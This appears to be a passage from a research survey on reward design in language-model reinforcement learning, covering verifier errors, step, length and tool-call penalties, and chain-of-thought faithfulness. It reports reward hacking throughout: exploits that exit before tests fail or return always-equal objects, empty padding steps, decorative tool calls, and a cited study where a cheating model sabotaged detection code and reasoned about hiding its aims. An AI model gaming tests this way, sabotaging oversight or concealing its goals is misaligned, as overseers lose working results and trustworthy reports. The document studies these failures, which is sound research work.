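A checker's systematic errors depend on something in the response, so a policy can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that accepted wrong answers containing a particular word. Accepting any answer with the word "python" cut accuracy on an arithmetic task from 85.6% to 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and one run began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked 50% of the time, the model ignored the trigger and learned almost normally.

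Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison offers a likely explanation. If honest attempts succeed 85% of the time, a policy earns more reward by using a trigger that always works, but not one that works half the time. A trigger that works 80% of the time earns more early in training, but loses that advantage if the policy's accuracy rises above 80%. This also explains why a verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to its later one, since a policy may rarely use the trigger at first and use it in nearly every response later.

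Studies disagree about whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite code experiments by Rad and colleagues in which the two error rates added up to 70%. The final score was lower when most errors were false positives (14.6) than when most were false negatives (16.0), and a clean verifier gave 20.8. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on GSM8K in which random false negatives did more damage.

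The model's success rate could explain the difference. If the model solves 80% of problems, rejecting 20% of its correct answers gives the wrong reward to 16% of rollouts, while accepting 20% of its wrong answers does so for only 4%. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, false positives affect more rollouts than false negatives. When the errors are systematic, false positives are clearly worse, because they can reward a policy for abandoning the task.

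False negatives can still lead to odd habits. When a verifier rejected answers in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. It therefore stopped writing "Certainly", which protected it from a second flaw that rewarded wrong answers containing that word. An OLMo model trained with the same two flaws collapsed. For ordinary formatting errors, one remedy is to have a small model re-examine only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from this, with each training step taking 6% longer.

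Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. Part of the reason may be that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Results from such models could make reward noise look less harmful than it is.

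### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Learning to cheat a verifier can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tests, either in additional training documents or in a prompt. They then trained it on programming environments from the company's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. One exploit ended the program with a success code before the tests could fail. Another returned an object that counted as equal to any expected answer.

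As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave more on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. Training had rewarded neither behaviour. Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

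Three remedies reduced the misbehaviour. The most direct was to prevent the cheating, for example by closing the loopholes or penalising the exploits. The second was to use a wider range of situations in safety training. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the harm came partly from the model learning to do something it classed as forbidden.

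The study shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads models to cheat, because the researchers supplied the exploits and chose vulnerable environments. Rewarding the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment may not have the same effect, since they look like honest attempts, but Zhang didn't test this. Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating itself, so a designer who wants working code still has to fix the verifier.

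## How policies cut their step count without reasoning better

A program can count tokens or tool calls without error, so a step penalty has no verifier to fool. But the count doesn't measure what the steps contain, so it falls by the same amount whether a policy drops padding or the work that would have led to the right answer.

A lower step count isn't necessarily a bad sign. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several length-control methods on mathematics and code and found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Whether shortening is useful depends on what the policy left out.

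### Stopping early and avoiding tools

The most drastic measured case comes from web-search agents. In *SlimSearcher*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a reward that multiplies a correctness factor (1 or 0) by a score for using few tool calls and a score for writing few tokens. In one run they left out the correctness factor. Each cell gives accuracy, average rounds of tool calls and average tokens.

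| Test | Full reward | Without correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 69.9% / 20.13 / 7,237 | 13.6% / 0.07 / 4,239 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 77.0% / 10.87 / 5,092 | 44.0% / 1.42 / 3,022 |
| BrowseComp | 32.8% / 47.22 / 10,883 | 0.7% / 0.20 / 7,395 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% / 19.51 / 11,497 | 12.4% / 1.17 / 4,898 |

The agent almost stopped searching. Xie and colleagues describe its answers as immediate and vacuous, but the token counts don't fit that description. On GAIA, a set of research questions, it still wrote more than half as much as before, so it seems to have reasoned at length from memory about questions that needed a search. The run shows only the effect of the efficiency terms on their own, since the reward gave no credit for correct answers.

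A policy may also learn to avoid tools when it is rewarded for right answers, but this is less certain. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training gives the model little reason to try tools it can't yet use well, so it may settle on avoiding them before it learns when they help. The same problem arises when a step penalty is small enough for extra steps to benefit a trained policy but too large for them to benefit an untrained one. They offer the argument as a criticism of an earlier method, without an experiment that isolates the effect. They did find that large values of their own penalty lowered accuracy, which is consistent with the argument but could have other causes.

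### Dropping checks and backtracking

A correct-only penalty can change how a model approaches a task it was never trained on. In experiments described in the LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a collaborator applied Arora and Zanette's penalty to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps of mathematics training. They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked how many spelling errors it contained.

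Before training, the model recited the text word by word and got the count right in 94 of 100 attempts. Afterwards it got 84 right. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so it could still be chance, but the change of method is visible in the model's reasoning. In half of the failures, it had judged whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. It chose this quicker method at the start, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its wording. It hadn't lost the ability to check each word, because it went back to doing so when the prompt told it to think step by step.

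Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up during the same training, so a developer who tracked only mathematics scores would have thought the model had become more efficient without performing worse.

Evidence about backtracking is harder to interpret. Arora and Zanette counted 19.14 backtracks per answer on MATH-500 before training and 6.39 after, but shorter answers have less room for backtracking. The LessWrong post therefore measured how often the model wrote "wait" per token, and this rate also fell during training. Among correct attempts at the same problem, the longest had a higher rate than the shortest, so a preference for short correct answers selects against frequent use of "wait". Neither measure shows how many of the missing checks would have caught an error, and in correct rollouts most presumably wouldn't have.

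### Moving work into units that carry no charge

Because the penalty depends on what counts as a step, a policy can lower it by packing the same work into fewer, larger steps.

An accidental step penalty led one model to cut its step count without reasoning better. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with a process reward model, a second network that scores each reasoning step. As a baseline, one version subtracted the average step score in the other responses to the same problem from each step's score. If that average is 0.2, a response whose scores add up to 0.6 nets 0 with three steps, −0.6 with six and +0.4 with one. The baseline therefore acted as a penalty on each step, and the model eventually wrote its whole solution as a single step with an enormous number of tokens (they report no figure). They avoided the problem by computing the baseline per token.

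A policy can reduce a penalty on text length by writing more densely. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which models under a word-count penalty learned to reason in Chinese, but don't report how often this happened. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would count a long sentence as one word, which probably explains the switch. Counting tokens would remove most of that advantage.

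Xie and colleagues expect that penalizing tool calls will make a model write more tokens to make up for what it didn't look up, so they penalize tokens too. They didn't measure this effect. Chen, Tang and colleagues compared token use and found that their agent made fewer calls and wrote fewer tokens than agents trained with plain GRPO. Perhaps each search result gives a model more to write about, so calls and tokens would tend to fall together.

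A policy could also lower its step count by merging several calls into one large program, though this is an argument without direct evidence. Chen, Tang and colleagues count a piece of Python code as one call, whether it adds two numbers or tries a million candidates, and they report the number of calls but not the size of the programs. Weighting each tool by its running time would make the penalty better reflect the computation used. Xie and colleagues give every tool the same weight and name this as a limitation.

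### When each step earns a reward

All these behaviours result from a negative per-step term. If the term is positive, the policy can raise its reward by adding steps, as Liu and colleagues saw when their model split its work into more, shorter steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of a process reward model's scores for each step, which ranged from 0 to 1. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97). Six empty steps at 0.97 add 5.82 to the reward, more than a correct answer does. The model carried on with single words and emoji, and its total reward was 146.42.

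Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the data. With only the reward for correct answers, it rose to 30.6%.

A constant per-step penalty doesn't reliably stop a policy from gaining reward by adding empty steps. If an empty step scores 0.97 and the penalty is 0.5, each empty step still adds 0.47 to the total reward. If the penalty is 1, an empty step lowers the total by 0.03, but a useful step that scores 0.8 lowers it by 0.20, so the policy gains by cutting useful steps. Gao and colleagues tested a constant penalty on artificial solutions padded with repeated or meaningless steps, and the padded versions could still score higher than the originals.

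They proposed two remedies. Clipping replaces each step's score r<sub>k</sub> with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0),$$

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above η gets 0, and a weaker one gets a negative reward, so no number of extra steps can raise the total. The remaining incentive points the other way, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose anything.

The other remedy, which they call Delta, pays each step the difference between its score and the next one's. In a solution of K steps, the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for correctness, and the one before it keeps its own score. The sum is

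$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \cdots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

When the rewards are added up, every score after the first cancels out, as the potentials do in Ng and colleagues' theorem. If the scores before the final step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the three rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to the first score, 0.9. Adding ten steps in the middle would not change the total. The scores can still guide training, because the rewards from any later step onward add up to that step's own score, and the update uses this sum to evaluate the step.

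Clipping alone gave 30.3%, Delta alone 30.7% and the two together 31.4%. The remedies clearly stopped the damage, but the gain over rewarding only correct answers was less than a point for this model, so the process reward model may not have been worth adding.

Cheng and colleagues got better results from step scores by replacing the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step determines the value of the solution. Pan and colleagues explain in their survey that a few high-scoring steps can make up for a wrong one under a sum, but not under a minimum.

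With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 25. The model had learned to write preliminary thinking that scored well without going on to solve the problem. By step 80 its average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the best checkpoint reached 49.3%, against 48.3% for training on checked answers alone, and on one benchmark it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

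Around training step 270, the process scores shot up while correctness fell sharply. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the scoring network, which rates each step with no information about whether another follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if it turns out to be the whole answer. Scoring a solution by its lowest-rated step probably contributes too, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest solution has very few steps. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

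### Tool calls made for show

Developers often reward search agents for well-formed tool calls and a correct final answer. An agent can earn both rewards by searching, ignoring the results and answering from memory. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and describes two symptoms. The agent comes to rely on one or two tools whatever the question, and its reasoning doesn't change when someone alters what the tools return.

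Their evidence for the first symptom is a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its calls across tools, from 0 if it uses only one to 1 if it uses all equally. The measure fell throughout training for DeepResearcher, an existing search agent, but that could also happen if the agent had correctly learned which tool was best. The second symptom is better evidence of decorative calls, since an agent that uses its search results should react when they change.

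As a remedy, Ma and colleagues make the agent state after each tool call whether the result helped and cite the passages it relied on. A valid citation scores +1 and an invalid one −1, averaged over the steps, so extra steps don't increase the total. But an agent that answers without any tools gets 0 for this part of the reward and one with perfect citations gets 1, so the reward still favors making at least one call on a question the agent could answer unaided. They shift the weight towards the final answer as training proceeds, which should reduce this incentive.

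### Whether shorter reasoning explains less

People sometimes read a model's chain of thought to find out why it gave an answer. Length pressure could make that harder if the model leaves out the real reason or writes in a form people can't follow. The switch to Chinese is an example of reasoning that's hard to follow, at least for English-speaking readers, but most of the measurements concern whether the model leaves out the real reason.

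Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure: a hard cutoff, L1's target length and the group-relative penalty from Kimi k1.5. To measure faithfulness, they showed other models a question and the trained model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a similar question. They then repeated this with the chain of thought included. The score is

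$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}},$$

where the two values of a are the prediction accuracies with and without the reasoning. If reading it raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed a third of the errors and the score is 33%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but the amount of shortening was a poor guide to the loss:

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before → after |
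|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, target length | about 70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group-relative | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from inconsistent answers. If a model gives answer A to the same question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, even if its reasoning accurately describes how it decides. Changes in consistency correlated at 0.87 with changes in faithfulness, compared with 0.46 for changes in length. In a diabetes task, the original Olmo model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for nearly everyone else. After training with a target length, the model still named glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but its answers followed glucose much less closely, and faithfulness dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

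A separate test measured whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought could tell that something in the prompt had changed the answer. When the influence was the user's opinion, the monitor's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When the influence was a misleading remark in a medical question ("Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer"), the score fell by 0.1 or less in most settings. The exception was the tightest target, 512 tokens, where it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. With that target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning had ignored the remark in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%.

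Other studies disagree about how a length penalty affects monitoring. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted a harmful one and confirmed it on toy tasks. The LessWrong post reported an improvement. In its experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning presented the hint as the reason more often if the length penalty had been stronger.

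Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, partly because they counted any mention of certain keywords as faithful. Under that rule, a model that writes "the professor says A, but I should think for myself" and then answers A counts as faithful. The post requires the model to state in its reasoning that its answer depends on the hint, and by that standard Arora and Zanette's models became more faithful as the penalty increased. Shorter answers tend to be more faithful anyway, but with the strongest penalty about 59% of the improvement remained after allowing for length, which the experimenters couldn't explain.

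These results are more compatible than they first appear. The post's score covers only answers that the hint had changed, so erratic answers don't lower it, but they account for most of the decline in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' main measure. On this evidence, moderate shortening looks fairly safe for detecting an outside influence on an answer, but it usually isn't safe for predicting what the model will do next.

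Shortening can also change behaviour unrelated to legibility. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for compressing reasoning often weaken a model's safety, resistance to hallucination or robustness across languages, and that the kind of damage varies by method. A variant that took these properties into account cut length by 19.3% with much smaller losses.

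### Measuring cost against the cheapest success

The simplest fix for early stopping is a correctness gate, which rewards efficiency only when the answer is correct. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues) applies one to length, and SlimSearcher applies one to tool calls and tokens together. The collapse in Xie and colleagues' ablation shows how much the correctness factor matters in their setup. A gate doesn't determine how to compare two correct answers, though, and a fixed penalty per call has the same drawback on hard questions as a fixed length penalty.

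Xie and colleagues compare each successful rollout with the one in its group that used the fewest calls. If that rollout made C<sub>min</sub> calls and another made C, the other's score for tool use is

$$\frac{2e^{-\delta}}{e^{-\delta}+1}, \qquad \delta = \frac{C - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}.$$

The success with the fewest calls scores 1, and a success with twice as many scores 0.54, whether the counts are one and two or twenty and forty.

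The formula penalizes tool calls too heavily when C<sub>min</sub> is zero. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a single call makes δ enormous. One lucky guess without tools would then cut the reward of every properly researched answer in the group to almost zero, the same as a wrong answer's.

In the ablation, the run with the full reward used 21% to 37% fewer tool rounds across the four tests than the run without the comparison. Its accuracy was about six points higher on GAIA and lower by about one point or less on the other three, so the comparison mostly improved efficiency rather than accuracy. But the run without the comparison seems to have had no incentive to use fewer rounds. A fairer test would replace the comparison with a fixed penalty per tool call.

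Chen, Tang and colleagues use the cheapest success too, but weaken the penalty on hard questions. They also make sure that at least two of the 16 rollouts for each question use no tools, so that training reveals whether the model could have managed without them. If d is the share of rollouts that failed and c the number of calls, a rollout's original reward R becomes

$$\bigl[d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c - c_{\min})}\bigr]\,R.$$

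Suppose one correct rollout used no tools and another made three tool calls. The rollout with three calls gets a reward of 0.29 if 12 of the 16 rollouts were correct, and 0.88 if only these two were. In the second case, a lucky guess without tools lowers the other rollout's reward much less than it would in SlimSearcher.

Removing this adjustment on a 7-billion-parameter model raised calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 per question. The extra calls didn't help, as the F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On MATH, calls hardly changed and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%.

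The formula also mishandles negative rewards. A malformed rollout has R = −1, and multiplying that by a fraction makes the penalty smaller. If half the group is correct, a malformed rollout with three extra tool calls gets −0.52 instead of −1, so the formula as written rewards extra calls in malformed rollouts. This may rarely matter once a model has learned the format.

### Budgets that grow with the task

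Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, set a separate budget for each task. They train models to use 343 tools in 20 simulated services such as banking and calendars. Part of the reward depends on how many of the required calls the model makes. On its own, this invites surplus calls, because each additional one might match something on the list. They therefore subtract a penalty proportional to

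$$\frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n^{*} + \lceil \beta n^{*} \rceil,$$

where n is the number of calls made, n* the number in a reference solution and β the slack. With β = 0.5, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six, and two exploratory calls cost nothing.

They retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without the slack, and again without the penalty:

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
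|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Budget with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Budget without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On the first two benchmarks, a tight budget did worse than no penalty. This could be because the model stopped making calls to gather information, but the ablation reports only scores, not call counts, so it doesn't confirm this.

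The 6.6-point drop from removing the slack is also suspiciously large, given how small the penalty is. On a four-call task without slack, a fifth call lowers the reward by about 0.019, while completing one more required step raises it by 0.125. GRPO can magnify such a small difference when the rollouts in a group are otherwise equal, as it does with length penalties. But when Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained the same model with the same reward on data from a different teacher model, its BFCL score dropped by 6.4 points, from 29.0 to 22.6, and they describe the results of that comparison as within noise. The drop from removing the slack is only slightly larger, so it needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

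## Experiments that compare the rewards on the same task

To isolate the effect of a step penalty, an experimenter would train the same model twice on the same task, adding the penalty to only one run and changing nothing else, and repeat the pair several times. Most published experiments change something else along with the penalty or run each setting only once.

### A penalty on every step in Sokoban

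In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve six-by-six boards with one box, given a picture of the board and up to 15 turns. The sparse reward gives 10 for solving the puzzle and subtracts 0.1 for an invalid action. The dense reward does the same, but also subtracts 0.1 per step, adds 1 when the box enters a target square and subtracts 1 when it leaves.

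Each reward was tested with five algorithms. GRPO compares whole rollouts, and GiGPO also compares actions that different rollouts took from the same position. The other three are versions of PPO. PPO* estimates the value of the situation at every token, Turn-PPO does so once per turn, and VETTA, the paper's own method, does both.

| Algorithm | Success, sparse reward | Success, dense reward | Change in points |
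|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | +32 |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | −16 |
| PPO* | 35.4% | 29.2% | −6 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | +1 |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | −4 |

The puzzle has only one box, so placing it solves the puzzle, and the bonus for placing it just raises the reward for success from 10 to 11. If the episode ends when the box is placed, a solution in five steps earns 10.5, a solution in 15 earns 9.5, and a failure after 15 earns −1.5. The dense reward is therefore close to a terminal reward with an ordinary step penalty. With several boxes, the bonus would spoil the test of the step penalty, because a player could earn part of the reward without finishing.

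The player can't quit early, so every failure that uses all 15 steps receives the same total penalty, which cancels out under GRPO. The penalty matters mainly in groups with several successes, where it ranks short solutions above long ones. That ranking could teach a model to waste fewer moves and so finish more puzzles within the limit. Chen and colleagues report success rates but not solution lengths, so it's hard to tell whether this happened.

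It also wouldn't explain why GiGPO, which compares rollouts in much the same way, got worse. Chance may explain much of both results. Each percentage comes from a single training run, and Chen and colleagues tested the resulting model three times on the same 128 boards. Their error bars of one to four points measure only how much the results vary when the same model plays again. Separate training runs can differ far more. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on length penalties, two runs with the same reward ended 25 points apart.

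Average success across the five algorithms rose from 58.2% to 59.4%, but the average for the four other than GRPO fell by 6.5 points. Turn-PPO solved two more puzzles in 384 attempts.

VETTA's sparse run also favored faster successes, because its turn-level estimates use a discount factor of 0.95. A success on turn 15 therefore counts for about half as much as one on turn 1, while the step penalty lowers the reward by only 13% over the same range. Adding the penalty to a method that already discounts this heavily may not change much.

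### Discounting in AppWorld

Two recent papers reached opposite conclusions about whether to discount rewards. The first, *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A typical request is to move the wake-up alarm earlier and turn off all other alarms. Programs check the final state of the apps after the agent finishes.

Ma and colleagues run those checks after every turn of training and base a reward on the change in the share that pass. If a request has three checks, passing one adds 0.167 and undoing it subtracts 0.167. Completing the request adds another 1. Each turn's advantage has two parts. The first compares the attempt's total undiscounted reward with that of other attempts at the same request. The second is the sum of discounted rewards from that turn onwards.

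They trained models of three sizes, three times each, with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1. The table gives the average share of requests completed on the standard test set, including for plain GRPO, which has no progress rewards and no discount.

| Model | Plain GRPO | Progress rewards, γ = 0.95 | Progress rewards, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.3% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 72.8% | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 75.0% | 65.1% | 78.7% |

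Removing the discount improved results by about 3, 10 and 13 points. The smallest improvement is about two standard errors and could be due to chance, but the other two are closer to three standard errors. With the discount, the two larger models did worse than plain GRPO, so the discount more than cancelled the benefit of the progress rewards.

In the training data, the discount favored short attempts. When every attempt at a request succeeds, they all have the same total reward, so only the turn-level part can distinguish them. In more than 90% of these groups of attempts, the shortest received the highest average credit. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts without a discount, this happened in only 5% to 16% of groups.

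The discounted agents did learn to take fewer turns. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter model, with requests sorted by how often plain GRPO completed them:

| Requests | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the discount removes turns needed for the harder requests. They add that success on easy requests hardly changes. That is true of the 4-billion-parameter model, but this model's success rate on easy requests fell by almost seven points.

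Some of these losses don't seem optimal even under the discounted reward. With γ = 0.95, seven extra turns are worth taking if they raise the chance of success by at least 44%. On hard requests they roughly doubled it, so the longer attempts would have earned more even after discounting, and training shortened them too much. On medium requests the two policies earn about the same, and on easy ones the shorter policy earns slightly more. This calculation is rough because it leaves out the progress rewards and uses average turn counts that include failed attempts.

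One possible explanation is that the model learned to hurry on requests it always completed and then hurried on the others too. Ma and colleagues tested something close to this by discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. The 9-billion-parameter model then completed 73.6% of requests and the 35-billion-parameter model 74.3%, while the smallest model lost nothing. For the two larger models, discounting these groups produced between a third and a half of the total loss. The rest appeared only when they also discounted groups that contained failures.

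GiGPO shows a similar pattern with the same progress rewards. Removing its discount raised completion from 69.8% to 75.3% for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 57.0% to 74.4% for the largest one, but made no difference to the smallest. The discount can therefore do harm under more than one way of assigning credit. Neither result shows the effect of discounting a terminal reward alone, because both methods also use progress rewards.

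### Why removing the discount hurt a database model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Progress-SQL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to turn questions into database queries written in SQL. During training, the model had up to four attempts at each question. After a wrong attempt, a program compared the query with the correct one and showed the model which parts differed, such as a missing link between two tables.

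The reward for correctness is 2 on the first attempt, 1 on the second, 0.5 on the third and 0.25 on the fourth. One experiment removes this decay and gives the model a reward of 2 for being correct on any attempt.

| Test | Before training | Trained without decay | Trained with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 52.3% | 47.5% | 64.3% |
| Spider (development set) | 79.7% | 61.3% | 87.1% |

Without the decay, the model clearly hacked its reward, which kept rising even though training left the model worse than it had been at the start. The average number of attempts fell at first, then rose again as the model came to rely on corrections.

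Much of the contrast with AppWorld comes from how the researchers test their models. An AppWorld agent can take up to 50 turns in both training and testing, and it needs them to carry out the request, so the discount pushes it to skip work that the test requires. The SQL model gets no feedback when tested and has to write each query in one go, so skill at repairing a query from hints doesn't help. It writes eight independent queries, and a vote picks the answer. The decay pushes the model towards the skill that this test measures.

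The rest of the SQL reward adds to the problem. It includes a payment for how much the last query improves on the first, and a deduction of 0.25 if there is no improvement. As printed, the formula applies that deduction even to a model that is right the first time. Correct formatting and a query that runs earn 0.5 each, so being right at once earns

$$0.5 + 0.5 + 2 - 0.25 = 2.75.$$

A model that writes a wrong but runnable query first and corrects it on the second attempt earns

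$$0.5 + 0.5 + 2\gamma + \Delta,$$

where γ is the decay per attempt and Δ, a number up to 1, measures the improvement. Without decay, this is 3 + Δ, so the model always gains by getting the first query wrong. With γ = 0.5 it is 2 + Δ, which is higher than 2.75 only if the first query was very far from correct.

Zhang and colleagues say the collapse happens because, without decay, the model has no incentive to be right early. Their formula suggests that the model also has an incentive to be right late, since the SQL reward measures progress from the model's own first attempt. AppWorld's progress reward doesn't create this incentive, because it measures progress from the state in which the request begins, which the agent can't make worse in advance.

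The experiment shows that this reward needs a decay, but it is weak evidence that training over several turns generally needs one. A version trained on single attempts, with no corrections and no improvement bonus, reached 61.2% on BIRD and 84.8% on Spider, within about three points of the full method.

### Charging for each tool call

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. As the model trained with a reward only for correct answers, its code calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

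They then continued training with a charge of 0.05 per call, which they applied only to correct answers. A correct answer earns 1 before the charge and a wrong one earns −1. The model can make at most 16 calls, so a correct answer always earns at least 0.2 and the model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. Calls on the validation problems fell from 6.83 to 2.77. On the final tests, the two versions of each model compared as follows:

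| Model and test | Correctness only | With charge |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% / 2.2 calls | 92.4% / 0.3 calls |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% / 4.5 | 35.8% / 2.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% / 8.6 | 24.2% / 2.5 |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1% / 0.5 | 94.9% / 0.1 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% / 3.2 | 59.2% / 1.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% / 4.1 | 53.3% / 1.7 |

The smaller model's average accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.8%, while its calls fell by two thirds. The larger model's average accuracy rose by about half a percentage point. The worst result, the drop on AIME 2024, was ten fewer correct answers in 240 attempts at 30 problems, which could easily be chance. Most of the calls the models stopped making therefore seem to have contributed little to accuracy.

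The charge is higher, in effect, on easy problems. If the model succeeds with probability p after c calls, its average reward is p(2 − 0.05c) − 1. One more call pays for itself only if it raises p by at least about

$$\frac{0.05\,p}{2 - 0.05\,c}.$$

For a model that makes two calls and is right 92% of the time, this is 2.4 percentage points. For one that makes 4.5 calls and is right 40% of the time, it is 1.1 points, because the penalty applies only when the model succeeds. The smaller model cut its calls most on GSM8K, the easiest test. But it also cut them more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, even though it solves fewer of the 2025 problems, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

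The comparison has two confounds. The penalized model started from the finished model trained only on correctness, so it had more training, and it made 32 attempts per problem instead of 16. A fairer control would continue training on correctness alone for just as long, with 32 attempts per problem.

Group size alone probably didn't reduce the calls, because models trained with groups of 8, 16 and 32 in another set of runs all averaged about five calls. But Zeng and colleagues describe those runs as variations on the reward that penalizes calls. If the runs did use that reward, the penalty had almost no effect in them, and the paper doesn't explain why.

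Zeng and colleagues also report that access to tools lowers accuracy on problems the models could solve without them. That would help explain why fewer tool calls did no harm, but some of the drop in accuracy comes from how they chose the problems. They called a problem simple if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools. The model met that threshold on some problems by luck, so its accuracy on them would tend to fall in any new set of attempts, with or without tools.

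### Charging only for repetition

Dupty and colleagues raised the success rate in the ALFWorld household game by penalising only repeated replies. The penalty for each repeat was 1/40 of the success reward. Without the penalty, the agent repeated itself in 59% of steps. At that rate, the penalties over 50 steps would total about three quarters of the success reward.

The penalty reduced looping but didn't stop it. These are the figures for familiar scenes after 100 training steps:

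| | No penalty | Penalty on repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Different places visited per episode | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% |
| Invalid commands per episode, after the first | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Valid command straight after an invalid one | 47.2% | 59.9% |

The penalised agent still made almost five further invalid commands per episode.

Dupty and colleagues also report a much lower repetition rate of 11.5% for an agent they trained for longer, against 45.3% for an agent trained with GiGPO. These agents differ in learning algorithm as well as penalty, and the comparison counts a step as repetitive if either the command or the reply occurred before. It is therefore weaker evidence of the penalty's effect than the controlled pair.

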